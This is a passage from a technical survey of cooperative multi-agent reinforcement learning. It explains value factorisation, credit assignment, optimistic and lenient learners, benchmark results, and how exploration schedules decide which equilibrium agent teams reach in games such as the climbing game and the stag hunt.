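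| Joint action | True payoff | Sum, all tried equally | Monotonic, all tried equally | Sum, each plays A 10% of the time | Monotonic, each plays A 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both A | 10 | 6.5 | 10 | −1.34 | 0.53 |
| One A, one B | 0 | 3.5 | 1.33 | 1.26 | 0.53 |
| Both B | 4 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 3.86 | 4 |

When the data covers the actions evenly, both methods misjudge some payoffs but still pick the best joint action. When the agents rarely play A, both methods fit the common outcomes at the expense of the rare one and estimate the team's possible payoff of 10 at 0.53 or less.

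Later methods loosen the constraint. Weighted QMIX gives less weight to joint actions that turned out worse than the current estimate, so the fit is most accurate for the better ones. Amato reports that there is always a weighting with which the agents' separate choices form the best joint action, although the convergence proof does not extend to neural networks. QPLEX can represent any team value whose best joint action consists of each agent's own highest-valued action, including the one in the coordination game. QTRAN replaces the structural constraint with extra terms in the training loss, but more recent methods often outperform it. None of these methods helps if the agents never try A together.

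Adding up a separate value for each agent can favour the wrong joint action even when the training data covers all actions evenly. In *The Representational Capacity of Action-Value Networks for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Castellini, Oliehoek and colleagues (2019) trained networks on 100,000 random plays of a game in which six agents earn 6 if exactly one of them sends a telegram, and nothing otherwise. Staying idle earns an agent 0.94 on average and sending earns 0.19, so the sum is highest when everyone stays idle, which earns nothing. Networks that assigned values to pairs or triples of agents also misjudged the case in which nobody sends.

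### Crediting one agent's action

COMA, which Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018, tackles credit assignment with a centralised critic. It compares what happened with what the agent could have expected if it had chosen again from its own policy while everyone else's action stayed the same:

$$A_i(s, a) = Q(s, a) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i' \mid h_i)\, Q(s, (a_i', a_{-i}))$$

The agent that walked away from a resource just as its teammate picked one up earns no credit for walking away, because the score would have risen anyway and both terms are equal. This is the kind of credit described in the first section, based on what the team would lose without the agent, but computed for a single action.

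In the coordination game, an agent that plays A a fifth of the time gets a credit for A of 10 − 2 = 8 if its partner also plays A, and 0 − 3.2 = −3.2 if its partner plays B. When the partner also plays A a fifth of the time, the credit averages −0.96 for A and 0.24 for B, so the agent still drifts towards B. The subtracted term doesn't depend on the action the agent took, so it reduces noise without changing the average direction of learning, but it relies on accurate values for actions the agent did not take. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) reports that COMA performed well below MADDPG and QMIX on two standard sets of tasks in an earlier benchmark.

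### Old data and shared networks

Deep Q-learning stores past experience in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it. With several learners, much of that experience comes from a time when the other agents behaved differently. One correction reweights each stored sample by how much more or less likely the other agents' actions have become:

$$w = \frac{\pi_{-i}^{\text{now}}(a_{-i} \mid s)}{\pi_{-i}^{\text{then}}(a_{-i} \mid s)}$$

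In the corridor, the second robot used to leave the way clear 75% of the time and now does so 25% of the time. Old samples with the way clear get a weight of 1/3, and those with it blocked get a weight of 3. The weighted average success rate is then 0.35, the correct current figure. A simpler correction, called a fingerprint, adds two numbers to each observation, one for how far training had progressed and one for how often the agents were exploring at random. The network can then learn how results varied with the stage of training, without a model of any teammate.

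Foerster and colleagues compared the two in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017). For networks without memory, reweighting improved performance slightly and the fingerprint improved it greatly. Combining them brought no further gain. As random exploration declined, most of the weights shrank to nearly zero, so only a few stored experiences still contributed to learning. The fingerprint kept all of them in use. PPO avoids the problem by discarding each batch after a few updates, but it needs a steady supply of fresh data.

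If the agents have the same kinds of observations and actions, they can also share one network. Every agent's experience then trains the same policy, and Yu and colleagues found that this made learning more efficient. But agents that share a policy choose with the same probabilities whenever their observations are the same. In the telegram game, the best such policy is for each agent to send with probability 1/6, which succeeds only 40% of the time. Adding a label to each agent's observation allows one network to produce different roles, so one agent can send while the rest stay idle.

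### Limiting the updates and taking turns

PPO's limit on policy change works through the quantity that each agent maximises:

$$\min\left(\rho_i A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_i\right), \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_i^{\text{new}}(a_i \mid h_i)}{\pi_i^{\text{old}}(a_i \mid h_i)}$$

The advantage $A_i$ is how much better the action turned out than expected, and $\epsilon$ is the limit described in the first section, usually 0.2.

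*Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) found that independent agents trained without clipping performed poorly in all six scenarios tested. Lowering the learning rate did not restore their performance, so clipping does more than slow learning. The researchers suggest that it blocks occasional disastrous updates, which would also disrupt the other agents' learning.

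However, clipping limits each agent's update separately, so if ten agents each make their action 20% more likely, their joint action becomes about six times as likely. Simultaneous updates can also cancel each other out. For example, suppose two robots at a narrow doorway earn a point if exactly one of them goes through, and each goes 90% of the time. Each would do better to wait, because the other usually goes. But if both drop to 10% in one large update, their success rate stays at 18%. If the first robot drops to 10% and the second takes that into account, the second keeps going 90% of the time and they succeed 82% of the time.

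HAPPO, which Kuba and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses this idea. It updates the agents one at a time, in a random order, and multiplies each agent's advantage by the policy ratios of those that have already changed:

$$M_i = \left(\prod_{j \text{ updated before } i} \rho_j\right) A$$

Here $A$ is the advantage of the whole joint action. The idealised method guarantees that the team's expected return never falls, but the practical version only approximates this. Updates take longer because each agent has to wait for the one before it, and the agents normally have separate networks. The guarantee doesn't rule out a poor equilibrium. If both agents in the coordination game always play B, neither can improve the return by switching first.

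### Detecting a sudden change

All the methods so far assume that behaviour changes gradually. After an abrupt change, such as a new teammate or a different reward, it may be better to discard old data or explore again, but the training program first has to detect the change. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Saberi Khomami and Vassileva, 2026) presents a detector that needs only the return from each episode. It averages the last eight returns, measures how sharply that average is moving, and raises an alarm when the latest ten measurements have a clearly different distribution from earlier ones.

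The researchers tested the detector on a pair of agents trained with MADDPG. One agent announced the colour of a target and the other moved towards it. Halfway through 40,000 episodes, the researchers changed either the reward or the colours. The detector took about 250 to 260 episodes to respond, and had raised roughly ten false alarms in the 20,000 episodes before the change. The same statistical test missed the change in two of three runs when applied to the raw returns. It responded faster when applied to the smoothed returns, taking 52 episodes in the case of the colours, but it had raised about 300 false alarms beforehand, or one every 67 episodes. An alarm within 52 episodes could therefore easily have been a coincidence.

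The full detector's delay is far shorter than its typical gap between false alarms, so it was detecting real changes. However, the study had only three runs of each kind, and it changed the task while the agents kept learning as before. A drop in the team's return also doesn't show whether the task or a teammate caused it. The study did not test what the agents should do after detecting a change.

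### The simple methods that caught up

By 2020, most research on cooperative teams focused on factorisation and other elaborate uses of central information. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues then tested independent PPO in 16 scenarios of the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, in which a team of StarCraft II units fights the video game's built-in AI at its hardest setting. Each agent's critic received only that agent's observations. Independent PPO beat QMIX in three difficult scenarios. It also beat another team's reported results for multi-agent PPO (MAPPO), which uses a centralised critic. In the corridor scenario, independent PPO won 80% of its battles and MAPPO won none.

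The agents were only partly independent, because they shared network parameters and so learned from each other's experience. They had no central information about the state.

Yu and colleagues followed with a broader study and gave MAPPO, independent PPO and QMIX equally large searches for good settings. They trained on a single desktop machine with one graphics card. Across 23 StarCraft scenarios, with six runs each, the two PPO versions did at least as well as QMIX in most cases. These are the median win rates, in percent, for five of the harder ones:

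| Scenario | MAPPO | Independent PPO | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| corridor | 100.0 | 98.4 | 84.4 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 88.3 | 84.4 | 9.4 |
| 27m_vs_30m | 93.8 | 69.5 | 39.1 |
| MMM2 | 90.6 | 86.7 | 87.5 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 84.4 | 82.8 | 82.8 |

MAPPO scored 0 in corridor in the earlier comparison, but 100 after Yu and colleagues gave the critic a mixture of global information and details specific to each agent, and found settings that worked. A comparison of two algorithms can therefore largely reflect how well researchers implemented them. Results also varied widely between runs in some scenarios, with a standard deviation of 33 points for independent PPO in 6h_vs_8z.

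In six football exercises, PPO scored in 66% to 95% of attempts and QMIX in 3% to 16%. The agents observed the whole pitch, so the independent and centralised versions of PPO did not differ. The clearest evidence for a centralised critic came from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. With two players, independent PPO averaged 24.00 points out of 25 and MAPPO 23.89. With five, independent PPO fell to 20.75 and MAPPO only to 23.04. The 27-unit battle in the table shows a similar gap. In these two tasks, easier value learning seems to have outweighed the noise from a centralised critic, which Lyu and colleagues expected to grow with the team.

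These results are consistent with the theory of independent learning. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest that a long battle breaks one hard act of coordination into a series of easier ones. They also found that independent PPO can fail on small payoff tables. Many StarCraft scenarios need little memory or information-gathering, a weakness discussed in the section on checking results.

More recent work supports a qualified version of the finding. *TABX* (2026), which introduces a fast battle simulator, found that both PPO versions were strong in most scenarios and that the independent one was ahead in three. QMIX beat independent Q-learning in several. Central information therefore seems to help Q-learning more reliably than it helps PPO. *Coordination Matters* (2026) still uses VDN, QMIX, QTRAN and MAPPO among its baselines for cooperative teams.

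### Choosing a tool

For a new cooperative task, independent PPO with a shared network is a sensible first attempt, since it is cheap to set up and hard to beat on many benchmarks. MAPPO with a critic that takes both histories and state is the natural second, especially for larger teams. If fresh experience is expensive, a Q-learning method that reuses old data may be worth the extra trouble. Beyond that, the choice depends on what is going wrong:

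| Symptom | Tool | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Value estimates lag behind teammates' changing behaviour | Centralised critic | Noisier policy updates, and inputs that grow with the team |
| Agents get credit for teammates' work | Value factorisation, or COMA's comparison | Factorisation can misrank joint actions; COMA needs accurate values for actions not taken |
| Training on stored experience makes results worse | Fingerprints, or PPO without a replay buffer | Extra inputs, or more fresh data |
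| Similar agents each learn slowly | One shared network | Agents need labels to take on different roles |
| Performance collapses after an update | Clipping, then one-at-a-time updates | Slower training |
| Returns shift abruptly after a stable period | Change detector | False alarms, and no indication of the cause |
| The team settles on a safe but poor joint action | A less restrictive factorisation, together with better exploration | More computation and more trials, with no guarantee of success |

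## How one agent's exploration misleads another

Teams can settle on a safe but poor joint action because each agent judges its own actions while its partners are still experimenting. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, studied this with the climbing game, which researchers still use to test new algorithms. One agent picks the row, the other picks the column, and both receive the number in the cell:

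| | Column plays A | Column plays B | Column plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row plays A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Row plays B | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Row plays C | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Suppose the column agent is new to the game and picks each action a third of the time. The row agent's three actions then earn these averages:

$$A: \frac{11-30+0}{3} = -6.33 \qquad B: \frac{-30+7+6}{3} = -5.67 \qquad C: \frac{0+0+5}{3} = 1.67$$

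A is the only action that can lead to a reward of 11, but it looks like the worst of the three. The column agent's average rewards against a random partner are −6.33 for A, −7.67 for B and 3.67 for C, so it prefers C as well.

### Climbing from 5 to 7

Both agents therefore start by playing C and earn 5. The row agent can earn more by switching to B, which pays 6 while its partner stays at C. The column agent then gains by switching to B too, which pays 7. The agents in Claus and Boutilier's experiment followed this path and stopped when both played B. From there, either agent would earn less by switching alone, and A would be the worst choice, at −30.

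Further exploration rarely helps. Suppose both agents have settled on B and each spends 10% of its plays exploring, choosing among all three actions at random. Each then plays A about once in 30 plays, so in 900 plays they try A together about once. In about 56 of those plays, one agent tries A while the other plays B, for a reward of −30 each time. The row agent's average reward for A is now −27.6, lower than when its partner was acting at random. If the partner divides its time between A and B, A is the row agent's best action only when the partner plays A more than 73% of the time.

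More exploration can prevent the climb to 7. If both agents explore more than 12% of the time, the row agent does better to stay at C, because the risk of −30 outweighs the gain from 5 to 6. Between about 8% and 12%, the row agent moves to B but the column agent stays at C, so the payoff stays at 6. Both move to B only if they explore less than 8% of the time. Claus and Boutilier point out that simultaneous exploration may have to be rare before a step up is worthwhile, but rare exploration also makes each step slower. They also give conditions, including exploration that fades over time, under which the agents' play reaches an equilibrium, though not necessarily the best one.

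### Why the best action looks bad

Relative overgeneralisation is the preference for an action that does fairly well with any partner over one that does best with the right partner. The term comes from evolutionary computation. Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, give an example with no penalties at all:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
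| A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| C | 0 | 6 | 7 |

Against a random partner, A earns 3.33 on average, B 3.67 and C 4.33, so both agents drift to C and earn 7 instead of 10. Wei and Luke note that this problem occurs only when each agent has at least three actions. In the two-action coordination game from the first section, A has the higher average against a random partner, and the agents settle on B only if they already lean towards it.

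In *Predicting and Preventing Coordination Problems in Cooperative Q-learning Systems*, Fulda and Ventura attribute the problem to how the agents record payoffs. In the climbing game, the row agent keeps a single estimate for action A, even though A can pay 11, −30 or 0 depending on the other agent's action.

Watching the partner's actions is not enough to solve this. Claus and Boutilier also trained agents that stored a separate value for every joint action. These agents could learn that A–A gave a reward of 11, but they weighted that reward by how often their partner had played A, and they did little better than independent learners. Centralised critics have the same limitation.

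Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, define a related idea, the shadowed equilibrium. One joint policy $\bar\pi$ is shadowed by another, $\hat\pi$, if the worst result of a single agent's departure from $\bar\pi$ is lower than the worst result of any such departure from $\hat\pi$:

$$\min_{i,\,\pi_i} u(\pi_i, \bar\pi_{-i}) < \min_{j,\,\pi_j} u(\pi_j, \hat\pi_{-j})$$

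In the climbing game, the payoff can fall to −30 when only one agent deviates from A–A or B–B, but it never falls below 0 when only one deviates from C–C. C–C therefore shadows both equilibria, although it is not an equilibrium itself.

Matignon and colleagues use the term "alter-exploration" for the disturbance that one agent's exploration causes in another's learning. If each of $n$ agents explores with probability $\varepsilon$, the chance that at least one of them is exploring is

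$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

If each agent independently explores with probability $\varepsilon = 10\%$, the chance that at least one explores on a given step is 19% for two agents and 65% for ten. In a game with random payoffs and penalties for failed coordination, independent Q-learning found the best outcome in every trial with two agents but in only 10% of trials with five.

Alter-exploration can also undo a good policy. Suppose both agents have learned to play A, and one tries B to explore. With a learning rate of 0.1, its partner's estimate of A's value falls from 11 to 6.9. A second experiment immediately afterwards lowers it to 3.2. The partner may then abandon A, although the other agent's policy never changed.

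C is the right choice if the partner will always be unreliable. *Lenience towards Teammates Helps in Cooperative Multiagent Learning* (Panait, Sullivan and Luke, 2013) observes that relative overgeneralisation favours robust solutions over optimal ones, and that some tasks call for robustness. The remedies below assume that the partner's bad choices are temporary.

### Optimistic learners

The simplest remedy is to remember the best result of each action and ignore the rest. Lauer and Riedmiller proposed this in 2000 under the name distributed Q-learning:

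$$Q_i(s,a_i) \leftarrow \max\left(Q_i(s,a_i),\; r+\gamma\max_{a_i'}Q_i(s',a_i')\right)$$

The initial estimates have to be low. In the climbing game, the row agent's estimates then rise to 11 for A, 7 for B and 5 for C, no matter how often A led to −30. A single play of A–A raises the estimate for A to 11, and two agents acting at random reach A–A after nine plays on average. Each agent also keeps its current choice until another action has a strictly higher estimate, which stops the two agents from choosing actions that belong to different, equally good equilibria. The method provably finds an optimal policy in any deterministic cooperative Markov game.

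Hysteretic Q-learning is less extreme. It takes bad results into account but learns from them more slowly:

$$\delta = r+\gamma\max_{a_i'}Q_i(s',a_i')-Q_i(s,a_i), \qquad Q_i(s,a_i) \leftarrow Q_i(s,a_i)+\begin{cases}\alpha\delta & \text{if } \delta\ge 0\\ \beta\delta & \text{if } \delta<0\end{cases}$$

with $\beta$ smaller than $\alpha$. Matignon and colleagues used 0.1 for $\alpha$ and 0.01 for $\beta$ in the climbing game. Against a random partner, the row agent's estimates then settle around 6.7 for A, 4.8 for B and 4.2 for C, so A moves from last place to first. Milder optimism is not enough. For A to look best, $\alpha$ has to be more than five times $\beta$ for the row agent and more than seven times for the column agent.

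Lenient learning changes the degree of optimism over time. Each action has its own temperature $T$, which falls a little whenever the agent chooses that action. A result above the current estimate always counts. The agent ignores a result below it with probability

$$\ell(s,a_i)=1-e^{-K\,T(s,a_i)}$$

where $K$ sets how quickly leniency fades. The agent starts by judging actions on their best results and ends by judging them on their average. Panait and colleagues used a similar rule with a starting temperature of 500 that fell by 0.5% per use. With their settings, an agent ignores about 99% of the disappointing results in its first thousand tries of an action. After about 1,430 tries it ignores half of them, and after 2,000 almost none.

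### Optimism with neural networks

Optimism is riskier in deep Q-learning, which tends to overestimate values anyway. Its target uses the highest of many noisy estimates, and the highest is often the one with the luckiest error. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QSIM*, derive an upper bound on this error for a team of $n$ agents with $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions each, assuming independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation $\sigma$:

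$$\mathbb{E}\left(\max_a \hat Q(a)\right)-\max_a Q(a) \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2n\ln|\mathcal{A}|}$$

With ten actions each, the bound is $3.0\sigma$ for two agents and $5.3\sigma$ for six. Their method replaces the maximum with a weighted average over the joint action with the highest estimate and those that differ from it in one agent's choice. For six agents, this average covers about 60 values. It makes the estimates less optimistic, whereas hysteretic learning makes them more optimistic.

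Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient*, avoid the problem by applying optimism to the policy update instead of the value estimates. They modify MAPPO's policy update to use $\max(A_i, 0)$ in place of the advantage $A_i$. Actions that did better than expected become more likely, and actions that did worse have no direct effect on the update.

In the climbing game, two agents acting at random receive an average payoff of −3.4. Relative to this average, the joint action A–A has an advantage of 14.4 and A–B a disadvantage of 26.6. Ordinary updates rank A last for the row agent. If negative advantages are set to zero, A's average advantage is 6.0, between 6.6 for B and 5.1 for C, so the row agent keeps playing A through the early updates. Once the team's average payoff passes 7, only A–A has a positive advantage.

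The modified method earned 275 over 25 repetitions of the climbing game, or 11 per play. MAPPO and HAPPO earned 175, or 7 per play, and a close relative of HAPPO earned 150, or 6 per play. Two general exploration methods also earned 175. They encouraged agents to try unfamiliar actions, but the agents still attributed low rewards to those actions when their partners' mistakes were the cause.

Zhao and colleagues report that their method beat strong baselines on 13 of 19 larger tasks and matched them on the other six. The tasks included simulated robots whose joints are separate agents and the cooking game Overcooked. On the robot tasks, the method learned more slowly at first because it discards the information in bad results. In Overcooked, hysteretic deep Q-learning did worst at its most optimistic setting, which also produced the highest value estimates. Zhao and colleagues prove that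 their method stays at an optimal policy once it reaches one, but not that training will reach one.

### When luck looks like value

All these methods assume that a bad result is the partner's fault. In a variant of the climbing game that tests this assumption, B–B gives a reward of 14 or 0 with equal probability. The average reward for B–B is still 7, so A–A remains the best joint action.

Once a distributed Q-learner has received 14 for B, it never lowers its estimate for B, which stays above the 11 for A. A hysteretic learner with the rates above values B–B at 12.7 after many plays. To keep this value below 11, $\alpha$ must be less than 3.7 times $\beta$, but A looks best against a random partner only if the ratio of $\alpha$ to $\beta$ is much higher. No fixed pair of learning rates meets both conditions. Optimistic policy gradients have the same weakness, because a payoff of 14 makes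 B more likely and a payoff of 0 does not make it less likely. Zhao and colleagues leave random rewards to future work.

One way out is to consider how often the best result occurs. Recursive FMQ, short for frequency maximum Q-value, stores both the average $Q$ and the maximum $Q_{\max}$ for each action, along with an estimate $F$ of how often the action earns its maximum. It ranks actions by a blend, which Zhang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *SCC-rFMQ Learning in Cooperative Markov Games with Continuous Actions*, write as

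$$E(a)=(1-F(a))\,Q(a)+F(a)\,Q_{\max}(a)$$

Two agents that always play B receive 14 half the time, so B's score is $0.5\times7+0.5\times14=10.5$, slightly below the 11 for two agents that always play A. If B–B paid 16 or −2 instead, its average would still be 7, but its score would be 11.5, above A's.

Matignon and colleagues compared several methods on these games, tuning the settings for each method and running 500 trials for each table entry. The table shows the percentage of trials that ended with A–A as the preferred joint action. In the last column, every payoff is random but has the same average as in the original game. The lenient learning results come from Panait and colleagues' own experiments.

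| Method | Original game | B–B pays 14 or 0 | All payoffs random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning | 16 | not tested | not tested |
| Win or learn fast | 0 | not tested | not tested |
| Distributed Q-learning | 100 | 7 | not tested |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | 100 | 82 | 0 |
| Recursive FMQ | 100 | 100 | 58 |
| Lenient learning | 99 | 99.9 | 94 |

Win-or-learn-fast changes an agent's policy slowly while the agent is doing well and quickly while it is doing badly. This protects the agent from other agents' exploration but not from a shadowed equilibrium. Hysteretic learning's 82% is better than the calculation above suggests. During early random play, the row agent's estimates are about 6.1 for B and 6.7 for A, so many pairs probably settled on A before B–B could look better.

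Lenient learning did well because its optimism fades separately for each action. When all payoffs were random, Panait and colleagues' agents first valued B at about 14 and chose it often. This lowered B's temperature, so the agents began to include its zero payoffs in their estimate, which fell. They had used A less, so its temperature was still high, and when they returned to it they gave more weight to its good results.

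The lenient agents had 7,500 plays to learn, compared with 1,000 to 5,000 in the survey, so the last row is not directly comparable with the others. Matignon and colleagues left lenient learning out because they found it too hard to tune. Plain independent Q-learning is also sensitive to its settings. In a similar game with large penalties, its success rate ranged from 0% to 97% depending on how quickly the exploration temperature fell, which the next section covers.

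Distributed Q-learning showed the same weakness in larger tasks. In one, two predators had to catch a randomly moving prey on a 10 × 10 grid, with a penalty of 50 for collisions or unsupported attacks. Distributed Q-learners made about 25 captures per 1,000 steps, compared with about 40 for hysteretic learners. In the last thousand trials, the distributed learners incurred 6,109 penalties and the hysteretic learners 3,333. Plain independent Q-learners incurred the fewest penalties, 2,325, but also made the fewest captures.

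In another task, four predators could tell only roughly where the others were. The same action in what looked like the same situation could lead to different results, and the distributed Q-learners failed to coordinate. When agents see too little of the state, the optimism of distributed Q-learning can fail even if the game's payoffs are fixed. No method in the survey handled every difficulty at once.

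### Discarding failed attempts

Palmer, Savani and Tuyls (2019), in *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, try to distinguish low returns caused by chance from those caused by poor coordination. For each action, an agent keeps an interval of returns that it treats as consistent with successful coordination. If an episode's return falls below the interval, the agent leaves that episode out of its training data. It learns as usual from the other episodes, including those with low returns within the interval.

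The top of the interval is the best return so far. The bottom starts at the same value and moves down slowly, but only after episodes with returns close to the best. A second cutoff, one standard deviation below the recent average, helps exclude failures once the interval has widened.

In the 14-or-0 game, the interval for B would ideally run from 0 to 14. The agent would then discard each −30 but keep the zeros, so its estimate for B–B would fall to 7, while its estimate for A would stay near 11. This works only if failed coordination gives a lower reward than the worst outcome of successful coordination.

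Palmer and colleagues tested the method in a grid world where two firefighters each collect equipment and then meet at a fire. Explosives, extinguishers and blankets stand for A, B and C. The firefighters receive a reward of 0.8 for two sets of explosives, 0.6 for two extinguishers and 0.4 for two blankets, but −1 for explosives with an extinguisher. In the version with misleading random rewards, two extinguishers earn 1 in 60% of episodes and 0 in the rest.

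Each method had 30 training runs per setting. When the firefighters chose their equipment in separate rooms, hysteretic learners with mild optimism tended to choose blankets. Stronger optimism corrected this when rewards were fixed, but led more agents to choose extinguishers when rewards involved chance. Lenient learners struggled when all rewards were random or when civilians got in the way. Training took too long if their leniency faded slowly, but if it faded quickly they were unprepared for later periods of poor coordination. Agents with negative update intervals mostly learned to choose explosives in all these settings, although a few runs fell short when every reward was random.

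The method relied on information that other tasks may not provide. The researchers' program specified which piece of equipment an episode had involved, so each agent could use the right interval. In a task without such clear choices, the agent would have to learn which episodes belong together.

Most methods did better when the firefighters collected their equipment in a shared area, where one could see the other's choice and respond. Making choices visible can therefore ease the problem without changing the learning rule. In an extreme case from Lin and colleagues, each agent's policy is a generated piece of code. In one run of the climbing game, both programs always play A and earn 11, and the comments in each give the other's commitment to A as the reason.

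## How much to explore, and when to stop

An exploration schedule sets how an agent's temperature changes during training. With a single agent, the schedule mostly affects how long it takes to find good actions. With several agents, each agent's temperature also determines how reliable a partner it is, so the schedule can determine which equilibrium they reach, if any.

### A model of learning with exploration

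Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, analyse smooth Q-learning, a continuous-time version of Q-learning with softmax exploration, for agents that play the same payoff table repeatedly. Let $x_i$ be the probability that an agent chooses action $i$, and $r_i$ the action's expected payoff against the others' current policies. Then

$$\frac{\dot{x}_i}{x_i} = \Big(r_i - \sum_j x_j r_j\Big) - T\Big(\ln x_i - \sum_j x_j \ln x_j\Big)$$

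The payoff term makes an action more likely if it earns more than the agent's average. On its own, this is the rule that produced chaos in rock-paper-scissors. The second term comes from entropy, $-\sum_j x_j \ln x_j$, which measures how evenly an agent spreads its choices. This term makes rare actions more likely and common ones less likely, with a strength set by the temperature $T$. If an agent splits its choices 90/10, the term raises the rare action's probability at a relative rate of $1.98T$ and lowers the common one's at $0.22T$.

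With two actions, the equation reduces to a rule for the log-odds $z = \ln(x_1/x_2)$:

$$\dot{z} = (r_1 - r_2) - Tz$$

A preference therefore fades at rate $T$ unless a difference in payoffs keeps renewing it.

Learning comes to rest at a quantal response equilibrium, where every agent's policy is a softmax of its payoffs against the others' policies:

$$x_i = \frac{\exp(r_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(r_j/T)}$$

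As $T$ approaches zero, these points approach Nash equilibria. At very high $T$, everyone chooses almost at random. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) gives the general definition, which allows any smooth rule that gives every action some chance of being chosen and better actions a higher chance.

Leonardos and Piliouras proved that each agent's total regret stays below a constant in any game, however long play continues. For an agent that starts by choosing at random among ten actions, the constant is $\ln 10$, or about 2.3. However, this regret is measured in a modified game that adds $T$ times the agent's entropy to its payoff, so an agent can have low regret and still earn little. They also proved that learning converges to quantal response equilibria in weighted potential games, potential games with a separate payoff scale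 for each agent, but this result doesn't determine which equilibrium the agents reach.

### Tipping from one equilibrium to another

In a stag hunt, two hunters each choose between a stag, which takes both of them to catch, and a hare, which either can catch alone:

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Suppose both hunters have the same temperature and choose stag with the same probability $x$. Stag then earns $4x$ and hare earns 3, so an equilibrium has to satisfy

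$$\ln\frac{x}{1-x} = \frac{4x-3}{T}$$

At low temperatures this has three solutions. Two are stable, one with mostly stag and one with mostly hare. The third lies between them, and if the pair plays stag less often than it does there, it moves towards hare.

| Temperature | Chance of stag at the stag equilibrium | Level below which the pair slides to hare |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | over 99.9% | 78.2% |
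| 0.20 | 99.2% | 82.9% |
| 0.25 | 97.2% | 86.7% |
| 0.27 | 95.3% | 89.4% |
| 0.28 | no such equilibrium | always slides |

The two levels meet at about 92.5% when the temperature reaches 0.279, and both disappear in a saddle-node bifurcation. This happens because when one hunter chooses stag slightly less often, the other's expected payoff from stag falls, so the other also chooses it less often. Near the equilibrium, a small drop in one hunter's log-odds lowers the other's payoff advantage for stag by $4x(1-x)$ times as much. The drop dies out while this factor is below $T$. The factor is only 0.03 at a temperature of 0.20, but it equals $T$ at the tipping point.

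Just above that temperature, the pair goes from choosing stag more than nine times in ten to almost never choosing it. Lowering the temperature again doesn't bring the hunters back to stag, because hare remains an equilibrium all the way down to zero, so a period of exploration leaves them with a payoff of 3 instead of 4. Raising the temperature further doesn't help either, because even hunters who choose at random pick stag only half the time, and stag is worthwhile only if the other hunter picks it at least 75% of the time.

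The same schedule can also move a team from a worse equilibrium to a better one. Suppose two agents earn 2 each if both play A, 1 each if both play B, and nothing otherwise. If both play B with probability $z$, B's advantage over A is $z - 2(1-z) = 3z - 2$. The equilibrium at B disappears above a temperature of about 0.321, where each agent still plays B 88% of the time. If the pair starts at B and the temperature rises past this point, both agents move to A and stay there as the temperature falls, so each agent earns 2 instead of 1.

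Leonardos and Piliouras proved that neither the gain nor the loss has an upper limit. In one of their games, with example numbers, two agents earn 100 each if both choose the first action and 2 each if both choose the second. If they split, the one that chose the first action earns nothing and the other earns 99. Learning depends only on the differences between an agent's own actions, and these are the same as in the game paying 2 or 1. The pair therefore switches to the second action at the same temperature, 0.32, but each agent's payoff falls from 100 to 2. If choosing the first action alone pays 1.5 instead of 0, a pair that starts out earning 2 each moves up to 100 each once the temperature passes 0.16.

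In symmetric games with two actions and two such equilibria, enough exploration leads to the action that earns more on average against a partner choosing at random, which game theorists call the risk-dominant action. In the stag hunt, hare earns 3 against such a partner and stag earns 2. In the game paying 2 or 1, A earns 1 and B earns 0.5.

### Why the path matters

Two exploration schedules that both start and end near zero can have different results. In the stag hunt, the agents keep hunting stag if the exploration rate peaks at 0.25 but switch to hare if it peaks at 0.35. A peak of 0.30 is the worst choice for someone who doesn't know which game the agents are playing, because it is high enough to make the hunters switch to hare but too low to move the pair stuck at B.

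How long the temperature stays above the tipping point also matters. One unit of time here is how long a payoff advantage of 1 takes to raise the log-odds by 1, ignoring exploration. If the hunters start from the stag equilibrium at a temperature of 0.20, they take about 150 units to fall to 50% stag when the temperature is raised to 0.28, but only about 33 when it is raised to 0.30. A short peak just above the threshold may therefore have no lasting effect.

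One agent can move the pair away from stag by exploring alone, but it needs a higher temperature than when both explore. If the second hunter barely explores, the first hunter's temperature has to exceed 0.91 before it chooses stag less than 75% of the time and the second stops choosing stag. *Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (2017) gives an example in which the agents' interests differ. Both earn nothing if their actions differ. If both choose the first action, they earn 10 and 2, and if both choose the second, they earn 5 and 4. The second agent's temperature stays at 2, while the first agent's rises from 1 to about 1.5, where only one equilibrium remains, and then returns to 1. Afterwards, the first agent's average payoff has risen from 4.2 to 7.3 and the second agent's has fallen from 3.3 to 1.5.

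When interests diverge in this way, the timing of both agents' schedules can matter. The battle of the sexes is another game where two agents want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. Leonardos and Piliouras ran it twice, changing only the second agent's schedule, and the two runs ended at different equilibria.

Another experiment used a shared-payoff game with ten actions per agent, starting from 100 different points. When both agents greatly increased their exploration and then reduced it, every run reached the best outcome. When one agent explored less, every run settled on a slightly worse outcome, even if it had started close to the best one.

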